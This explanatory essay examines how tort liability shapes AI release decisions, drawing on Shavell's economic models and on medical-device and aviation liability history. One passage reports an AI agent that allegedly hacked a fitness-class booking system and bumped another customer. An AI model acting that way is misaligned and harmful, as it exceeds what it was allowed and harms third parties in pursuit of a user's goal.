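# How Legal Liability Affects Whether and How AI Systems Are Deployed

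## How liability enters the decision to release a product

Legal liability is a duty to pay for harm one has caused. A driver who injures a pedestrian may be liable, and so may a company whose water heater bursts and floods a customer's house. In the United States and other common-law countries, most of the rules belong to tort law, which judges have built up case by case and legislatures sometimes amend. The payments compensate victims, and expecting to make them also changes what people and companies do before any accident happens.

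Such a company can keep offering its product and spend more on preventing harm (safer design). It can stop offering the product, delay it or restrict who may have it (withdrawal). Or it can move the activity, or the legal bill for it, to another firm, a user, an insurer or another country (risk shifting). Arguments for making AI companies pay for harm usually depend on their choosing safer design. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes liability as a direct financial incentive to find risks and build protections before release. But the incentive does not guarantee safer design. A company weighs the cost of safeguards against the damages it expects to pay, which cannot exceed what it owns, and weighs both against what the product earns.

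### Negligence, strict liability and immunity

Under negligence, a person or firm pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays regardless. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, wrote several of the standard papers on how these rules affect behaviour. Negligence is the dominant rule in practice, as Shavell observes in *Liability for Accidents* (2005), and courts keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities such as the use of explosives. In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (2018), he writes that courts must generally find an activity both highly dangerous, even when done with reasonable care, and uncommon before they impose strict liability. Shavell considers the second requirement a mistake, but as long as courts apply it, a chatbot in everyday use is unlikely to qualify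 for strict liability.

Product liability law makes manufacturers and sellers pay for harm from defective products. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that this liability remains strict for manufacturing defects, where an individual item comes out wrong, but has drifted toward negligence for defects of design and warning. A design defect is a danger that a safer feasible design would have reduced, so the injured person has to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. Complaints about AI models will tend to concern design or warnings, because a flaw in a trained model is usually present in every copy.

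Immunity bars some or all lawsuits against a class of firms. If the legislature grants it only to firms that meet stated requirements, it is called a safe harbour. A prominent American immunity is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which bars civil claims against online services for publishing other people's content.

When an AI system harms someone, it is often unclear who should pay, because several parties are involved. The developer trains the model. The deployer, a company or professional, puts it to use, often after adapting it, and a user then gives it a task. Axios reports an Australian case in which a user asked an AI agent (a system that can act on websites and accounts) to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped another customer. A court in such a case might hold the developer, the deployer, the user or the model's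 cloud host liable. Colorado has settled a small part of the problem. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes a 2026 state law that divides responsibility between developers and deployers according to their relative fault in certain discrimination suits over automated decisions.

Legislatures are considering liability laws written for AI, but US courts have so far mostly applied ordinary negligence and product liability law. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes a growing group of cases alleging strict product liability, negligence, failure to warn and violations of state consumer protection law. Some basic questions remain open, including whether a chatbot is a product. A federal court in Florida treated one as a product because the claims concerned specific design features, while OpenAI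 calls ChatGPT a service. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that judges who regard AI as useful to society will probably not hold its makers strictly liable as the law now stands. Plaintiffs would then have to prove negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, while norms of reasonable AI safety practice are still forming. The American Law Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a project that the institute's council approved in October 2024 to guide courts and regulators, also looks for principles in existing tort doctrine.

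### How much care a firm takes

Shavell's basic model concerns accidents that only the injurer can prevent. Let x be the injurer's spending on care, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, and h the harm if one happens. The expected cost to society is

x + p(x)h

and the best level of care, x\*, makes that sum as small as possible. Beyond x\*, another dollar of care prevents less than a dollar of expected harm.

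A strictly liable injurer pays h after every accident it causes, so its own expected cost is also x + p(x)h, and it chooses x\*. Under a negligence rule where courts require exactly x\*, an injurer who spends x\* owes nothing. One who spends less must pay for any accident, which makes its expected cost higher than x\*. The injurer therefore chooses x\* again, so in this simple setting the two rules produce the same level of care.

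A hypothetical product earns $100 million. Without safeguards, it has a 2% chance of causing $6 billion of harm, so the expected harm is $120 million. Safeguards costing $30 million cut the chance to 0.5% and the expected harm to $30 million. A strictly liable firm that can pay in full would add the safeguards, because it would expect to make $40 million with them (100 − 30 − 30) and lose $20 million without them (100 − 120). A court applying negligence would also require the safeguards, because they cost $30 million and avoid $90 million of expected harm. The firm would again add them, but it would keep $70 million because it would owe nothing for the accidents that still happened.

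The result depends on what courts can observe. Under strict liability, a court only has to measure the harm, but under negligence it must also determine how much care was right and how much the defendant took. Shavell points out that the negligence standard leaves out any precaution a court cannot observe, such as how often a driver checks the mirror. A strictly liable injurer would still have a reason to take that precaution. Mistakes by courts can have the opposite effect, because a firm that fears a wrong finding of negligence may spend more than x\* to keep a margin of safety. Both problems are plausible for AI, where much of the care is internal testing that outsiders rarely see.

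### Whether the firm releases the product at all

The level of care is how safely someone does something, and the level of activity is how much they do it, if at all. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) showed that the two liability rules affect the level of activity differently. Under negligence, taxi drivers who take due care owe nothing if they hit a pedestrian. Their fares therefore leave out the cost of those accidents, so passengers take more rides than they would if fares included it, and more pedestrians get hurt. Under strict liability, the drivers pay for the accidents and raise their fares to cover them, so demand falls.

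Let z be the number of times someone engages in the activity and b(z) their total benefit from it. Social welfare, b(z) − z(x + p(x)h), is highest when the person takes care x\* and continues until the benefit of one more trip, b′(z), falls to x\* + p(x\*)h. A strictly liable injurer stops at that point. Under negligence, a careful injurer continues until b′(z) falls to x\*, because others bear the remaining expected harm, p(x\*)h. This excess activity matters most when the activity stays dangerous even with good precautions. Courts could in principle prevent it by asking whether a defendant should have driven, or sold, less. They mostly do not, and Shavell suggests that they would struggle to determine the right amount.

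The argument is strongest when the victims are strangers to the seller. Customers who know a product's risk take it into account and buy less, even if the seller isn't liable to them. In Shavell's example of food poisoning in restaurants, diners who underestimate the risk eat out too often under a negligence rule. Under strict liability, the price of the meal includes the expected loss, so their mistake doesn't lead them to eat out too often, at least when money can repair the harm. A user of a medical chatbot is a customer, like the diner, while a company whose network an AI agent breaks into is a stranger, like the pedestrian.

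If the hypothetical product earned 50 instead of 100, a strictly liable firm that can pay in full would lose 10 with safeguards (50 − 30 − 30) and 70 without them, so it would withdraw the product. Under negligence, the same firm would add the safeguards, owe nothing and make 20. If the product is worth no more to society than the 50 it earns, withdrawal is the right outcome, and the negligence rule leads the firm to sell a product that costs society 10 more than it is worth.

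### Firms that cannot pay

Both rules assume that the firm can pay. A judgment-proof firm has too few assets to cover the harm it may cause. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that such a firm treats any liability above its assets as equal to its assets. His example is an electric utility worth $100 million deciding whether to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. The utility may build when it should not, and may then spend too little on safety.

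A strictly liable firm whose assets y are less than the harm h minimizes x + p(x)y instead of x + p(x)h, and it releases the product whenever its benefit exceeds that smaller sum. For example, if a firm with assets of 1,000 releases the product that earns 50 without safeguards, it faces a 2% chance of losing 1,000. That is an expected cost of 20, which leaves an expected profit of 30. With safeguards, its expected profit is only 15 (50 − 30 − 5). The firm therefore releases the product without safeguards, which a firm able to pay in full would not do.

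| Rule | What the firm can pay | Profit without safeguards | Profit with safeguards | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | All 6,000 | −70 | −10 | Withdraws |
| Strict liability | 1,000 | 30 | 15 | Releases unprotected |
| Negligence | All 6,000 | −70 | 20 | Releases with safeguards |
| Negligence | 1,000 | 30 | 20 | Releases unprotected |

This problem is somewhat less severe under negligence than under strict liability. A firm that adds safeguards avoids liability altogether under negligence but only reduces its chance of being liable under strict liability, so it gains more from adding them under negligence. In the example, a firm needs assets of more than 2,000 for safeguards to be worth their cost under strict liability, but only 1,500 under negligence.

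In the same example, under strict liability and with earnings of 50, a firm with assets between 2,000 and 4,000 releases the product with safeguards, a richer firm withdraws it, and a poorer firm sells it without safeguards. If the rich firm's customers then turn to the poor one, expected harm rises from zero to 120, four times what the rich firm would have caused by selling a version with safeguards. This kind of risk shifting can happen without anyone planning it.

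*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that large firms, like small ones, can be judgment-proof, and that studies of environmental liability find strong evidence of the effect. An AI developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars could pay for nearly any ordinary accident and still be unable to pay for a catastrophe.

Insurance alone does not solve the problem. Shavell calculates that a party with $30,000 in assets that insures against a $100,000 liability spends 70 percent of its premium on losses it would never have borne, so it may reasonably buy little cover or none. A legislature can respond with a financial responsibility rule, which requires a firm to hold insurance, a bond or assets to cover the harm it may cause. Compulsory insurance works well when insurers can check a firm's precautions and set premiums accordingly. When they cannot, a fully insured firm has less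 reason to be careful than an uninsured one that might lose everything it owns. A minimum asset requirement avoids this problem but excludes some small firms whose products are worth having. Shavell also discusses direct safety regulation, criminal penalties, and making a wealthier party pay for harm caused by a poorer one whose conduct it can control. An obvious case for the last remedy is a large developer whose model a small company deploys.

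### Benefits that the seller cannot charge for

Withdrawal was the right outcome in the example only because the seller's earnings of 50 equalled the product's whole value. A product is often worth more than the seller earns from it, because some customers would have paid far more than the price and other people benefit without buying it. For example, a diagnostic tool that catches an infectious disease early also protects the patient's neighbours. The welfare measure in Shavell's 1980 paper includes the benefits to all parties, but a firm deciding whether to release a product counts only its own revenue as a benefit.

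Suppose that the product earning 50 also gives other people benefits worth 40. Released with safeguards, it is worth 30 to society (50 + 40 − 30 − 30). The strictly liable firm still withdraws it, and society loses that 30, because the firm pays for all of the harm but collects only part of the benefit, which leaves it with a loss of 10. Under negligence, the firm would release the product with safeguards, so the rule's leniency about the level of activity, usually a weakness, is an advantage here. Withdrawal is correct only if the benefits to others are below 10.

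This accounts for much of the disagreement over AI liability. Someone who thinks AI systems greatly benefit people other than their paying customers should worry about withdrawal, while someone who thinks the price captures most of the value should worry more about excessive release. Uncharged benefits do not justify leaving out safeguards, though, because the unprotected version leaves society worse off by 30 even when those benefits are counted (50 + 40 − 120).

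### Dividing the bill between developer and deployer

Splitting liability along the chain weakens incentives much as a lack of assets does. In the example, safeguards costing 30 reduce expected harm by 90. A strictly liable developer that bears less than a third of the damages saves less than 30 by adding the safeguards, so it leaves them out, even though it could afford to pay the damages in full. Shavell proves that when several injurers act independently and split the damages under strict liability, they take too little care because none of them pays for the full harm. A negligence rule avoids this in theory, because a careless party pays all the damages if all the others were careful. So does an agreement among the parties to act together, which makes contracts between developers and deployers important.

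Prices can also shift legal costs from one company to another. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that sells access to a language model to several competing companies that deploy it. Only the deployers pay for accidents, but the developer still has some reason to invest in safety because it can charge more for access to a safer model. The higher fee does not return the full value of the investment, so the developer may invest too little. Competition generally pushes the deployers to invest more than would maximize the industry's total profit. Tsoy then extends the model to a developer that is itself liable and finds the case similar. Because the two sides bargain over the fee, a legal cost that falls on one can be passed to the other. The model covers frequent, lower-impact errors, such as toxic output or unqualified advice, and excludes catastrophic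 risks.

### Measuring the effect of a change in the law

Researchers can use theory to identify the conditions for each response, but they have to observe firms to learn how often those conditions hold. Simple comparisons are misleading because firms that face many lawsuits often sell more dangerous products than firms that face few. A higher accident rate among the heavily sued firms therefore does not show the effect of liability. Cautious firms may also have left the riskiest lines of business long before researchers began collecting data.

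Researchers can avoid much of this problem by studying changes in the law that firms did not choose. When a legislature or a high court changes the liability of a whole industry on a particular date, the new rule applies to good and bad firms at the same time, so their response is better evidence of its effect. The usual method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. Suppose a state makes producers of some good liable for accidents, and their output falls from 100 units to 80. Over the same years, output in a neighbouring state where the law does not change falls from 100 to 95. The method assumes that output in the first state would also have fallen by 5 without the new law, so it estimates the law's effect as a fall of 15 units.

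The estimate is reliable only if both groups would have followed parallel trends without the new law. Legislatures often act during a crisis, when the affected industry is already on a different path, and firms may lobby for a change or adjust before it takes effect. Risk shifting can also move activity into the comparison group. If output falls by 20 units in the state with the new law and 5 of those units reappear in the comparison state next door, the estimated fall is 25, although the two states together lost only 15. Accidents can fall because products are safer or because there are fewer of them, so researchers have to measure accidents per flight, per patient or per mile to distinguish safer design from withdrawal.

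## Medical devices: more safety research, but a loss of implant materials

Liability can encourage manufacturers to research safer products, but it can also discourage research, because new products may bring new lawsuits. Most of the large economic studies of which effect is stronger concern medical devices such as pacemakers, artificial hips and scanners. Liability seems to have encouraged research by the people who design and use these devices, but it discouraged research when it reached the chemical companies that supplied plastics for implants. Many of those companies stopped selling to implant makers, and patenting of implants fell by more than a third relative to other devices.

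### Liability costs and research spending

For a long time the debate relied on anecdotes. Rose-Ackerman (1994), in *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts*, found many of them convincing but judged the evidence as a whole inconclusive. The main statistical study at the time, published in 1993 by the economists W. Kip Viscusi and Michael J. Moore, compared large American manufacturers in the mid-1980s. Firms that paid more for product liability insurance generally also spent more on research and development, relative to their size. At the average level of liability costs in the sample, Viscusi and Moore estimated that liability raised research intensity by 15 percent. The effect was stronger for research on products than for research on manufacturing processes, as one would expect if firms were trying to avoid design defect claims. At very high liability costs, however, higher costs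 went with less research.

Because the study does not follow a change in the law, cause and effect could run either way. A firm that does a lot of research sells many new products, which may attract claims and push up premiums. An earlier study by Viscusi and Moore found that industries with high rates of patenting and technological change also had high liability costs relative to sales. In *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, Viscusi takes this as a sign that courts dislike novel technology, though he accepts that causality is hard to sort out. The same pattern would appear if research led to more claims. Insurance premiums are also an imperfect measure of liability, because many large firms insure themselves.

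Despite the 15 percent figure, Viscusi is critical of product liability. He argues that more research is not always worth its cost to consumers, and that firms learn little from very large, unpredictable awards about which precautions to take. He also cites Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd, who estimated that American states' liability reforms, including caps on damages, prevented 24,000 accidental deaths between 1981 and 2000. Because their estimate covers all accidental deaths except those involving motor vehicles, it cannot show whether products became safer or people benefited in some other way, such as from cheaper medical care.

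### States that limited doctors' liability

Alberto Galasso of the University of Toronto and Hong Luo of Harvard Business School have carried out most of the later research. In *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2016), they studied state laws that cap damages for pain and suffering. These caps reduce what a doctor can lose in a malpractice suit. Twenty-five states introduced, removed or reinstated a cap between 1985 and 2005, so Galasso and Luo could compare inventors in those states with inventors elsewhere, before and after each change.

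Their model begins with a doctor choosing between an established device and a new one. Let q be a device's benefit to the patient, r the risk of a bad outcome, and H the cost the doctor expects to bear if the outcome is bad. The doctor values a device at q − rH and adopts the new one if

q(new) ≥ q(old) − H × (r(old) − r(new))

If the new device is safer, the doctor will accept a smaller benefit to the patient, and will give up more benefit when H is higher. A cap lowers H, so doctors become less interested in devices whose main advantage is safety and more willing to try riskier devices that work better. Inventors adjust their research to match. A cap could increase or decrease total research, but the model predicts a decrease where existing treatments are risky enough.

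Galasso and Luo found that inventors in a state filed about 14 percent fewer medical device patents while a cap on malpractice damages was in force. A state with the median number of patents, 28 a year, would lose about four. The fall was large in surgery and orthopaedics, where about one doctor in five faces a malpractice claim each year, and undetectable in dentistry and optics, where the rate is below 3 percent. Patents for non-medical measuring instruments, which malpractice law should not affect, did not change. Texas and Ohio removed a cap during the period, and each then produced about 50 to 60 more device patents a year than a weighted mix of similar states.

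These checks make a coincidence unlikely, but it is less clear that companies were responding to the caps. Device makers sell across the country, so a cap in one state should discourage inventors in other states too, yet Galasso and Luo found almost no such effect. They note that practising doctors help to invent about a fifth of medical devices. In the years for which they could identify these doctors, only patents with a doctor among the inventors fell significantly. Much of the result may therefore come from doctors who invent things for their own use. The caps also had no detectable effect on applications to sell the highest-risk devices, or on the patents cited most often, citations being a common sign of importance.

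Galasso and Luo assumed that the caps worked through doctors, because federal law shielded device makers from many state claims. But *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) later noted that the extent of that shield remained uncertain until 2008. Some of the caps may also have reduced the manufacturers' own liability. In either case, lower liability was associated with less patenting, the reverse of what advocates of the caps usually predict.

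Liability is most useful for encouraging safety features that do little to attract customers. *Managing Medical Device Liability through Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2023) explains that a safety feature can be profitable because it attracts customers or because it prevents lawsuits. Syringes with retractable needles do both. Child-resistant medicine containers mostly prevent lawsuits, since many adults find them annoying to open. Without liability or regulation, a company would have little reason to sell them. Surgical robots attract hospitals with greater precision and faster recovery, but their makers still face lawsuits. Intuitive Surgical, which makes the da Vinci robot, faced 253 federal product liability cases between 2009 and 2022.

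### DuPont and the jaw implants

Vitek, a Houston company, was the leading American maker of implants for the joint that connects the jaw to the skull. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of polymer from the chemical company DuPont. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the implant in 1983, and oral surgeons quickly adopted it. Several years later, they began to find implants breaking into fragments and the surrounding bone wasting away. In January 1990 the FDA advised Vitek to warn surgeons against using more of them, and in June Vitek filed for bankruptcy, facing many lawsuits. The following year the FDA had to alert patients itself because, according to its release *Vitek Jaw Implant* (1991), the company was bankrupt.

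Vitek could no longer pay damages, so patients sued DuPont, whose total revenue from the polymer in the jaw implants had been a few thousand dollars. Galasso and Luo report 651 lawsuits involving 1,605 patients and their spouses in more than 40 states. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost the company over $40 million, or about $61,000 per lawsuit.

American courts generally do not hold a supplier liable for a finished product unless the material itself was defective or the supplier helped incorporate it into the product in a way that caused the harm. Since the 1950s, DuPont had also told implant makers that its materials were not made for medical use and that the makers must rely on their own medical judgment. Existing law and these warnings helped DuPont win in court, but only after it had paid for its defence.

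Similar litigation followed over silicone breast implants. Dow Corning, a leading manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in 1995, and patients sued its parent companies and other silicone suppliers. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning had already stopped selling materials to makers of permanent implants in 1992. In January 1993 DuPont told customers that it would do the same within about a year, blaming the "unpredictable and excessive costs" of dealing with implant manufacturers.

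The withdrawal affected companies with no connection to jaw or breast implants, including makers of pacemakers and heart valves. In an industry survey, about 60 percent of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Many of the others would sell only if the buyer promised to cover their legal costs and proved that it had the insurance and assets to do so.

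### Why a supplier leaves a small market

DuPont could do little to reduce the risk through safer design, because it sold a standard material and the danger came from how Vitek used it. In Shavell's model, more spending on care by DuPont would hardly have reduced the probability of an accident, unless DuPont had become an expert in every device made from its polymers. It could therefore either charge more or leave the implant market.

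Galasso and Luo model this choice. A supplier sells the same material to implant makers and to a much larger group of other industries. The implant makers differ in how much they would pay for a unit, from nothing up to 1, so at a price p the supplier sells 1 − p units to them. The material costs nothing extra to produce. Without liability, the supplier does best by charging 1/2, which earns it 1/4. If each unit sold for implants also brings an expected legal cost of l, its profit from implants is

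(p − l)(1 − p)

and its best price is (1 + l)/2. When l is 0.5, the price rises to 0.75, half of the original buyers drop out, and the profit shrinks to 1/16. When l is above 1, the supplier would have to charge more than any implant maker would pay, so it leaves the market. It keeps all its profit from the other industries.

Polymer suppliers lost very little money by leaving the implant market. By one estimate, their sales for implants were worth 0.005 percent of their revenue from other industries. If both markets were equally profitable per dollar of sales, a supplier that gave up implants lost about one dollar in every 20,000 of profit.

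The size of the market matters a great deal in practice, although in the simplest version of the model the decision depends only on whether l is above 1. The amount a plaintiff can collect depends on the supplier's total assets, while the supplier's reward for taking the risk depends only on its implant sales. Someone with a weak case gains little by suing a small company but may gain by suing DuPont, so a supplier that sells successfully to car and textile makers faces more legal risk when it sells to implant makers.

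Suppliers could in principle have covered that risk by charging implant makers a higher price or negotiating special contracts, but negotiating with many small buyers would probably have cost more than the sales were worth. Both sides would also have had to agree on the size of a risk that had just become much harder to estimate. Implant makers might have avoided the higher price by buying the same polymer through a wholesaler. A small company's promise to pay its supplier's legal costs is worthless once the company is bankrupt, which is when the supplier is most likely to need it.

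### The effect on implant research

To measure the damage, Galasso and Luo sorted American medical device patents from 1985 to 1995 into nearly 2,700 narrow technology classes. They counted a class as implant technology if at least 80 percent of its patents concerned implants, as about a tenth of the classes did, and compared these classes with the rest. They left out jaw and breast implants because the failures of those implants might themselves have discouraged research.

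Before 1990, implant classes averaged 0.52 fewer patents a year than the comparison classes. From 1990 on, the comparison classes averaged 2.06, so implant classes would have averaged 1.54 if the gap had stayed the same. They actually averaged about 0.98, which is 36 percent below that expected number. Because patenting of other devices was growing, the actual number of implant patents fell by less than 36 percent, if it fell at all.

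The two groups moved in parallel from 1985 to 1989, as the method requires. The gap appeared in 1990 and was about four times as large by 1995. Applications to the FDA for the highest-risk devices show a similar pattern, with an estimated fall of about half for implants.

When Galasso and Luo excluded companies that patented in both implants and other devices, the estimate shrank by only a sixth, which suggests that it does not mainly reflect firms moving their research from implants to other devices. There is also little sign that patients lost confidence in implants, since hospital records show no significant fall in implant operations relative to other procedures.

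Implant makers may also have been afraid of being sued themselves, which is harder to rule out. To test this, Galasso and Luo compared American implant makers with foreign ones. Foreign makers faced the same liability law when they sold in the United States, but they could more easily buy materials from suppliers abroad, some of which had few American assets for a plaintiff to pursue. Relative to other devices, implant patents fell by about 0.11 per class per year for foreign companies and 0.45 for American ones. American companies patent more to begin with, but the difference remained after adjusting for this. Patents that British, French and German offices granted to non-American applicants did not fall significantly.

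This is strong evidence that the loss of materials caused much of the decline, but patenting began to fall behind in 1990, two years before Dow left the market and three years before DuPont announced its exit. Implant makers may have seen the shortage coming, or something else may have caused some of the early decline. Galasso and Luo describe the suppliers' withdrawal as an important mechanism but not necessarily the only one.

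The suppliers that faced the lawsuits did not cut back their own research. Patenting of the polymers used in implants did not fall significantly, even at DuPont, because demand from other industries still made the research worthwhile. Patenting did fall among implant makers of every size, though by only 18 percent at the six largest, which had the money to offer suppliers better guarantees or look for other materials. It fell for frequently cited patents as well as rarely cited ones, so the suppliers' withdrawal did not just remove the least valuable projects.

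Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost patients, hospitals and manufacturers at least $4.1 billion a year. They combined other researchers' estimates of how much these groups gain when a hospital can choose from one more device with the estimated fall in FDA applications for pacemakers, cardiac catheters, artificial knees and artificial hips. The loss is $11.9 billion a year if hospitals would have adopted the devices at typical rates, and $4.1 billion if only 20 percent of hospitals would have considered each one.

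Both figures are rough. The estimates of a device's value come from 2009 to 2015, long after the events. More importantly, the calculation does not fully subtract the injuries that the missing devices might have caused, and Vitek's implant had also looked like a valuable new product at first. Nobody has estimated the net cost, so the $4.1 billion suggests only that the lost benefits could have been large.

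### The 1998 exemption for suppliers

Congress took eight years to respond. Broader product liability bills failed in 1992 and 1994, and President Clinton vetoed another in 1996. In August 1998 he signed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which protects suppliers of raw materials and components from lawsuits over implants. A supplier loses this protection if it helps design, test or produce the implant, or if its material is defective. The Act does not cover the silicone gel and envelopes in breast implants (Walter and Richards, 1999, *The Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998*).

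The Act mainly addressed the cost of being sued. The White House's draft *Statement of the President* (1998) for the signing acknowledged that courts had never found these suppliers liable. The suppliers feared that defending themselves would cost far more than they could earn from the sales. The Act therefore lets a supplier ask a court for early dismissal from a case. By 2016, suppliers had relied on the Act in five cases and won all five.

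Four or five years after the Act, implant patenting by American companies had returned to its earlier level relative to patenting of other devices. Galasso and Luo call this analysis illustrative. Patenting might have recovered without the Act, because implant makers had also been finding new materials and offering suppliers stronger guarantees, and the statistical evidence for the recovery is weaker than the evidence for the fall. Implant patenting never rose above its earlier relative level to make up for the fall, which suggests that inventions were lost rather than postponed.

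An exemption like this may leave patients with nobody to sue if an implant fails and its maker is bankrupt. Patients probably lost little from the exemption for raw materials, because suppliers were already winning in court. They would lose more in an industry where the supplier had often been at fault.

### When patients sue the device makers

DuPont was a supplier, but most lawsuits over devices target the manufacturer. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading device makers from 1995 to 2020. It examined 37 mass litigations, in which one federal court handles the early stages of many similar cases. These involved more than 215,000 cases against 16 of the companies.

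During litigation, the company being sued was about 40 percent less likely to apply to the FDA for a new product in the same narrow category. Litigation lasted about seven years on average. Competitors' applications in the category fell by about half as much. The sued companies' applications in other product lines did not fall, even in closely related ones, and applications in the affected category began to recover around the second year after the litigation ended.

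Some of this delay seems to be a legal tactic. A redesigned product can help plaintiffs argue that the old one was defective, so lawyers advise companies to be careful about changing a product during a lawsuit. Companies continued their research during litigation. They filed no fewer patents, and a larger share of those patents concerned safety. The devices they introduced during and after litigation had fewer reported problems, and a smaller share of those problems involved injuries or deaths.

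The safety result is tentative because Galasso and Luo did not know how many patients used each device. A device may have few reported injuries because it is safe or because hardly anyone uses it. The 40 percent figure may also be biased, since a failing technology might both attract lawsuits and leave a company with nothing good to launch. When they controlled for changes within each company's very narrow technology groups, the estimated effect was about half as large and the statistical evidence was weaker.

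Galasso and Luo also used two changes in the wider legal system to isolate differences in litigation that did not come from the products themselves. With either one, they again found that lawsuits reduced product launches. First, between 1999 and 2019 the FDA kept 5.8 million reports of device problems out of its public database, and only the public reports made lawsuits more likely. Second, the Supreme Court ruled in *Riegel v. Medtronic* in 2008 that patients generally could not bring state liability claims over features the FDA had approved in its strictest review. Lawsuits over devices that had passed this review then became less common compared with other high-risk devices.

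For a large manufacturer, the prospect of liability seems to encourage research, while an actual lawsuit delays products in one category for several years. But the sample leaves out most small companies, and mass litigation may put a small company out of business, as it did Vitek.

### Comparing polymers with a general-purpose AI model

Galasso and Luo expect suppliers to withdraw under three conditions, and they name AI and robotics as fields where this could happen. First, a large company sells an essential input to many industries and can refuse to serve a risky one. Second, many of its customers are small enough for a lawsuit to bankrupt them. Third, the risk is so uncertain, or contracts are so costly to write, that the supplier and its customers cannot agree on who should bear the risk.

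A company that sells one AI model to hospitals, banks, schools and software firms meets the first condition fairly well. It can forbid a use in its terms of service, and it loses little if that use brings in little money. The second condition also holds for many of its customers. If a start-up builds a medical assistant on the model and then goes bankrupt after a patient is injured, the developer is the obvious company to sue, as DuPont was. This suggests that developers would first abandon uses that combine serious injuries with low revenue, such as software for a rare disease. They would have much more reason to stay in a large market such as programming, even if the legal risk were considerable.

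The condition about contracts fits AI less well. A developer that runs its model on its own servers deals with customers through accounts, while a polymer maker may sell through wholesalers. Although the risks of new AI uses are hard to estimate, the developer can charge more for a risky use, ask for proof of insurance and cut off a customer that breaks the rules. Moderate liability may therefore lead to higher prices, whereas the polymer suppliers left the market. The developer of an open-weight model largely lacks these options because anyone can download and run the model.

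The analogy between DuPont and an AI developer is weakest on control, because DuPont could do almost nothing to make a jaw implant safer, while an AI developer trains the model, tests how it behaves and can usually change it after release. If the model recommends a dangerous dose to a patient, better training or a safeguard might have prevented it. Liability therefore gives the developer a reason to improve the product, so its position is closer to the device makers' than to DuPont's. An exemption copied from the 1998 Act would remove that reason. It might not even cover the developer, since a supplier that helps to design the finished product loses the protection, and training a model to answer medical questions arguably counts as helping.

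Some harms are closer to the DuPont case. A hospital might retrain a model on its own records, remove a safeguard and connect the model to equipment the developer has never seen. The developer would know little about the danger and have few ways to reduce it. An exemption for harm caused by such changes would weaken incentives much less than a general exemption, but courts would have to decide whether the change or the original model caused the injury.

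Leaving a market is also harder for an AI developer than it was for DuPont, which could stop supplying implant makers by refusing their orders. A developer that stops selling to medical companies still has ordinary users who ask its chatbot about their symptoms. To withdraw fully, it would have to train the model to refuse such questions. Users might find ways around the refusals, so the developer could still face some medical liability after losing its medical revenue.

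When a supplier withdraws, the effect on its customers depends on what else they can buy. Implant makers had few alternatives, and finding and testing a new material was expensive. A company that loses access to one AI model can often switch to another, so a large developer's withdrawal might reduce innovation less than the polymer suppliers' withdrawal did. The developer's withdrawal might also leave the riskiest uses to developers with fewer assets, or to open-weight models that nobody monitors.

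## Small aircraft: production stopped, then liability was limited

American manufacturers shipped about 18,000 small aircraft in 1978 and only 928 in 1994. As sales fell, the cost of lawsuits rose, and Cessna, the largest manufacturer, stopped making piston-engine planes in 1986. In 1994 Congress barred most lawsuits over planes more than 18 years old. Cessna resumed production, and the industry shipped 2,816 aircraft in 2000. Lawsuits help to explain why Cessna left the market and came back, but they probably explain less of the collapse than advocates of liability limits suggest. These advocates often present the episode as a clear case of lawsuits destroying an industry and reform reviving it.

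### The long tail

General aviation is all civil flying outside the commercial airlines, from recreational flights to corporate jets. *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), a Marginal Revolution post by the economist Alexander Tabarrok, notes that the average plane in the fleet is more than 24 years old and that thousands built in the 1930s and 1940s still fly. Before 1994, a manufacturer could be sued over almost any plane it had ever made, which the industry called its long tail of liability.

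*General Aviation* (2001), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's investigative agency, traces the growth in lawsuits to a 1963 California ruling that adopted strict liability for defective products. Courts in other states soon followed. The industry's yearly spending on claims and legal defence rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986.

Winning in court was expensive, as it was for DuPont. Rodriguez (2005), in *Tort Reform & GARA*, describes a study by the manufacturer Beech of 203 crashes over four years. Federal investigators attributed none of them to the plane's design or manufacture, and Beech won most of the resulting cases, but spent an average of $530,000 defending each claim. Cessna spent almost $25 million a year on lawsuits during the eight years when it made no piston planes, and at least one of those lawsuits concerned a 47-year-old plane.

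The industry's argument also has a problem, because Cessna still faced claims over its old planes after it stopped production. Those claims alone therefore gave it little reason to stop. In 1987 the three largest manufacturers put their liability costs at $70,000 to $100,000 for each new plane, but Works in Progress' *Planes, claims and automobiles* (2022) explains why this figure is misleading. If 50,000 of a company's planes are flying and its sales drop from 5,000 a year to 500, its total liability hardly changes, but the cost per new plane rises tenfold. A company deciding whether to build another plane should count only the claims that plane will bring.

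Claims over old planes could still matter indirectly. They used up cash, and investors had little reason to fund a company whose future profits might go to people injured in planes from the 1950s. A manufacturer also could not easily raise prices to cover the claims, because buyers could choose a used plane instead.

### Other causes of the slump

GAO consulted six experts, three of them from industry associations. They said liability played a large role in the slump, but also cited the recessions of the early 1980s and early 1990s, higher fuel and maintenance costs, and growing interest in other hobbies. Manufacturers had sold thousands of planes a year in the 1970s, and these could fly for 30 years or more, so buyers could choose from many cheaper used planes. Congress had also repealed a tax credit that made new planes more affordable for businesses.

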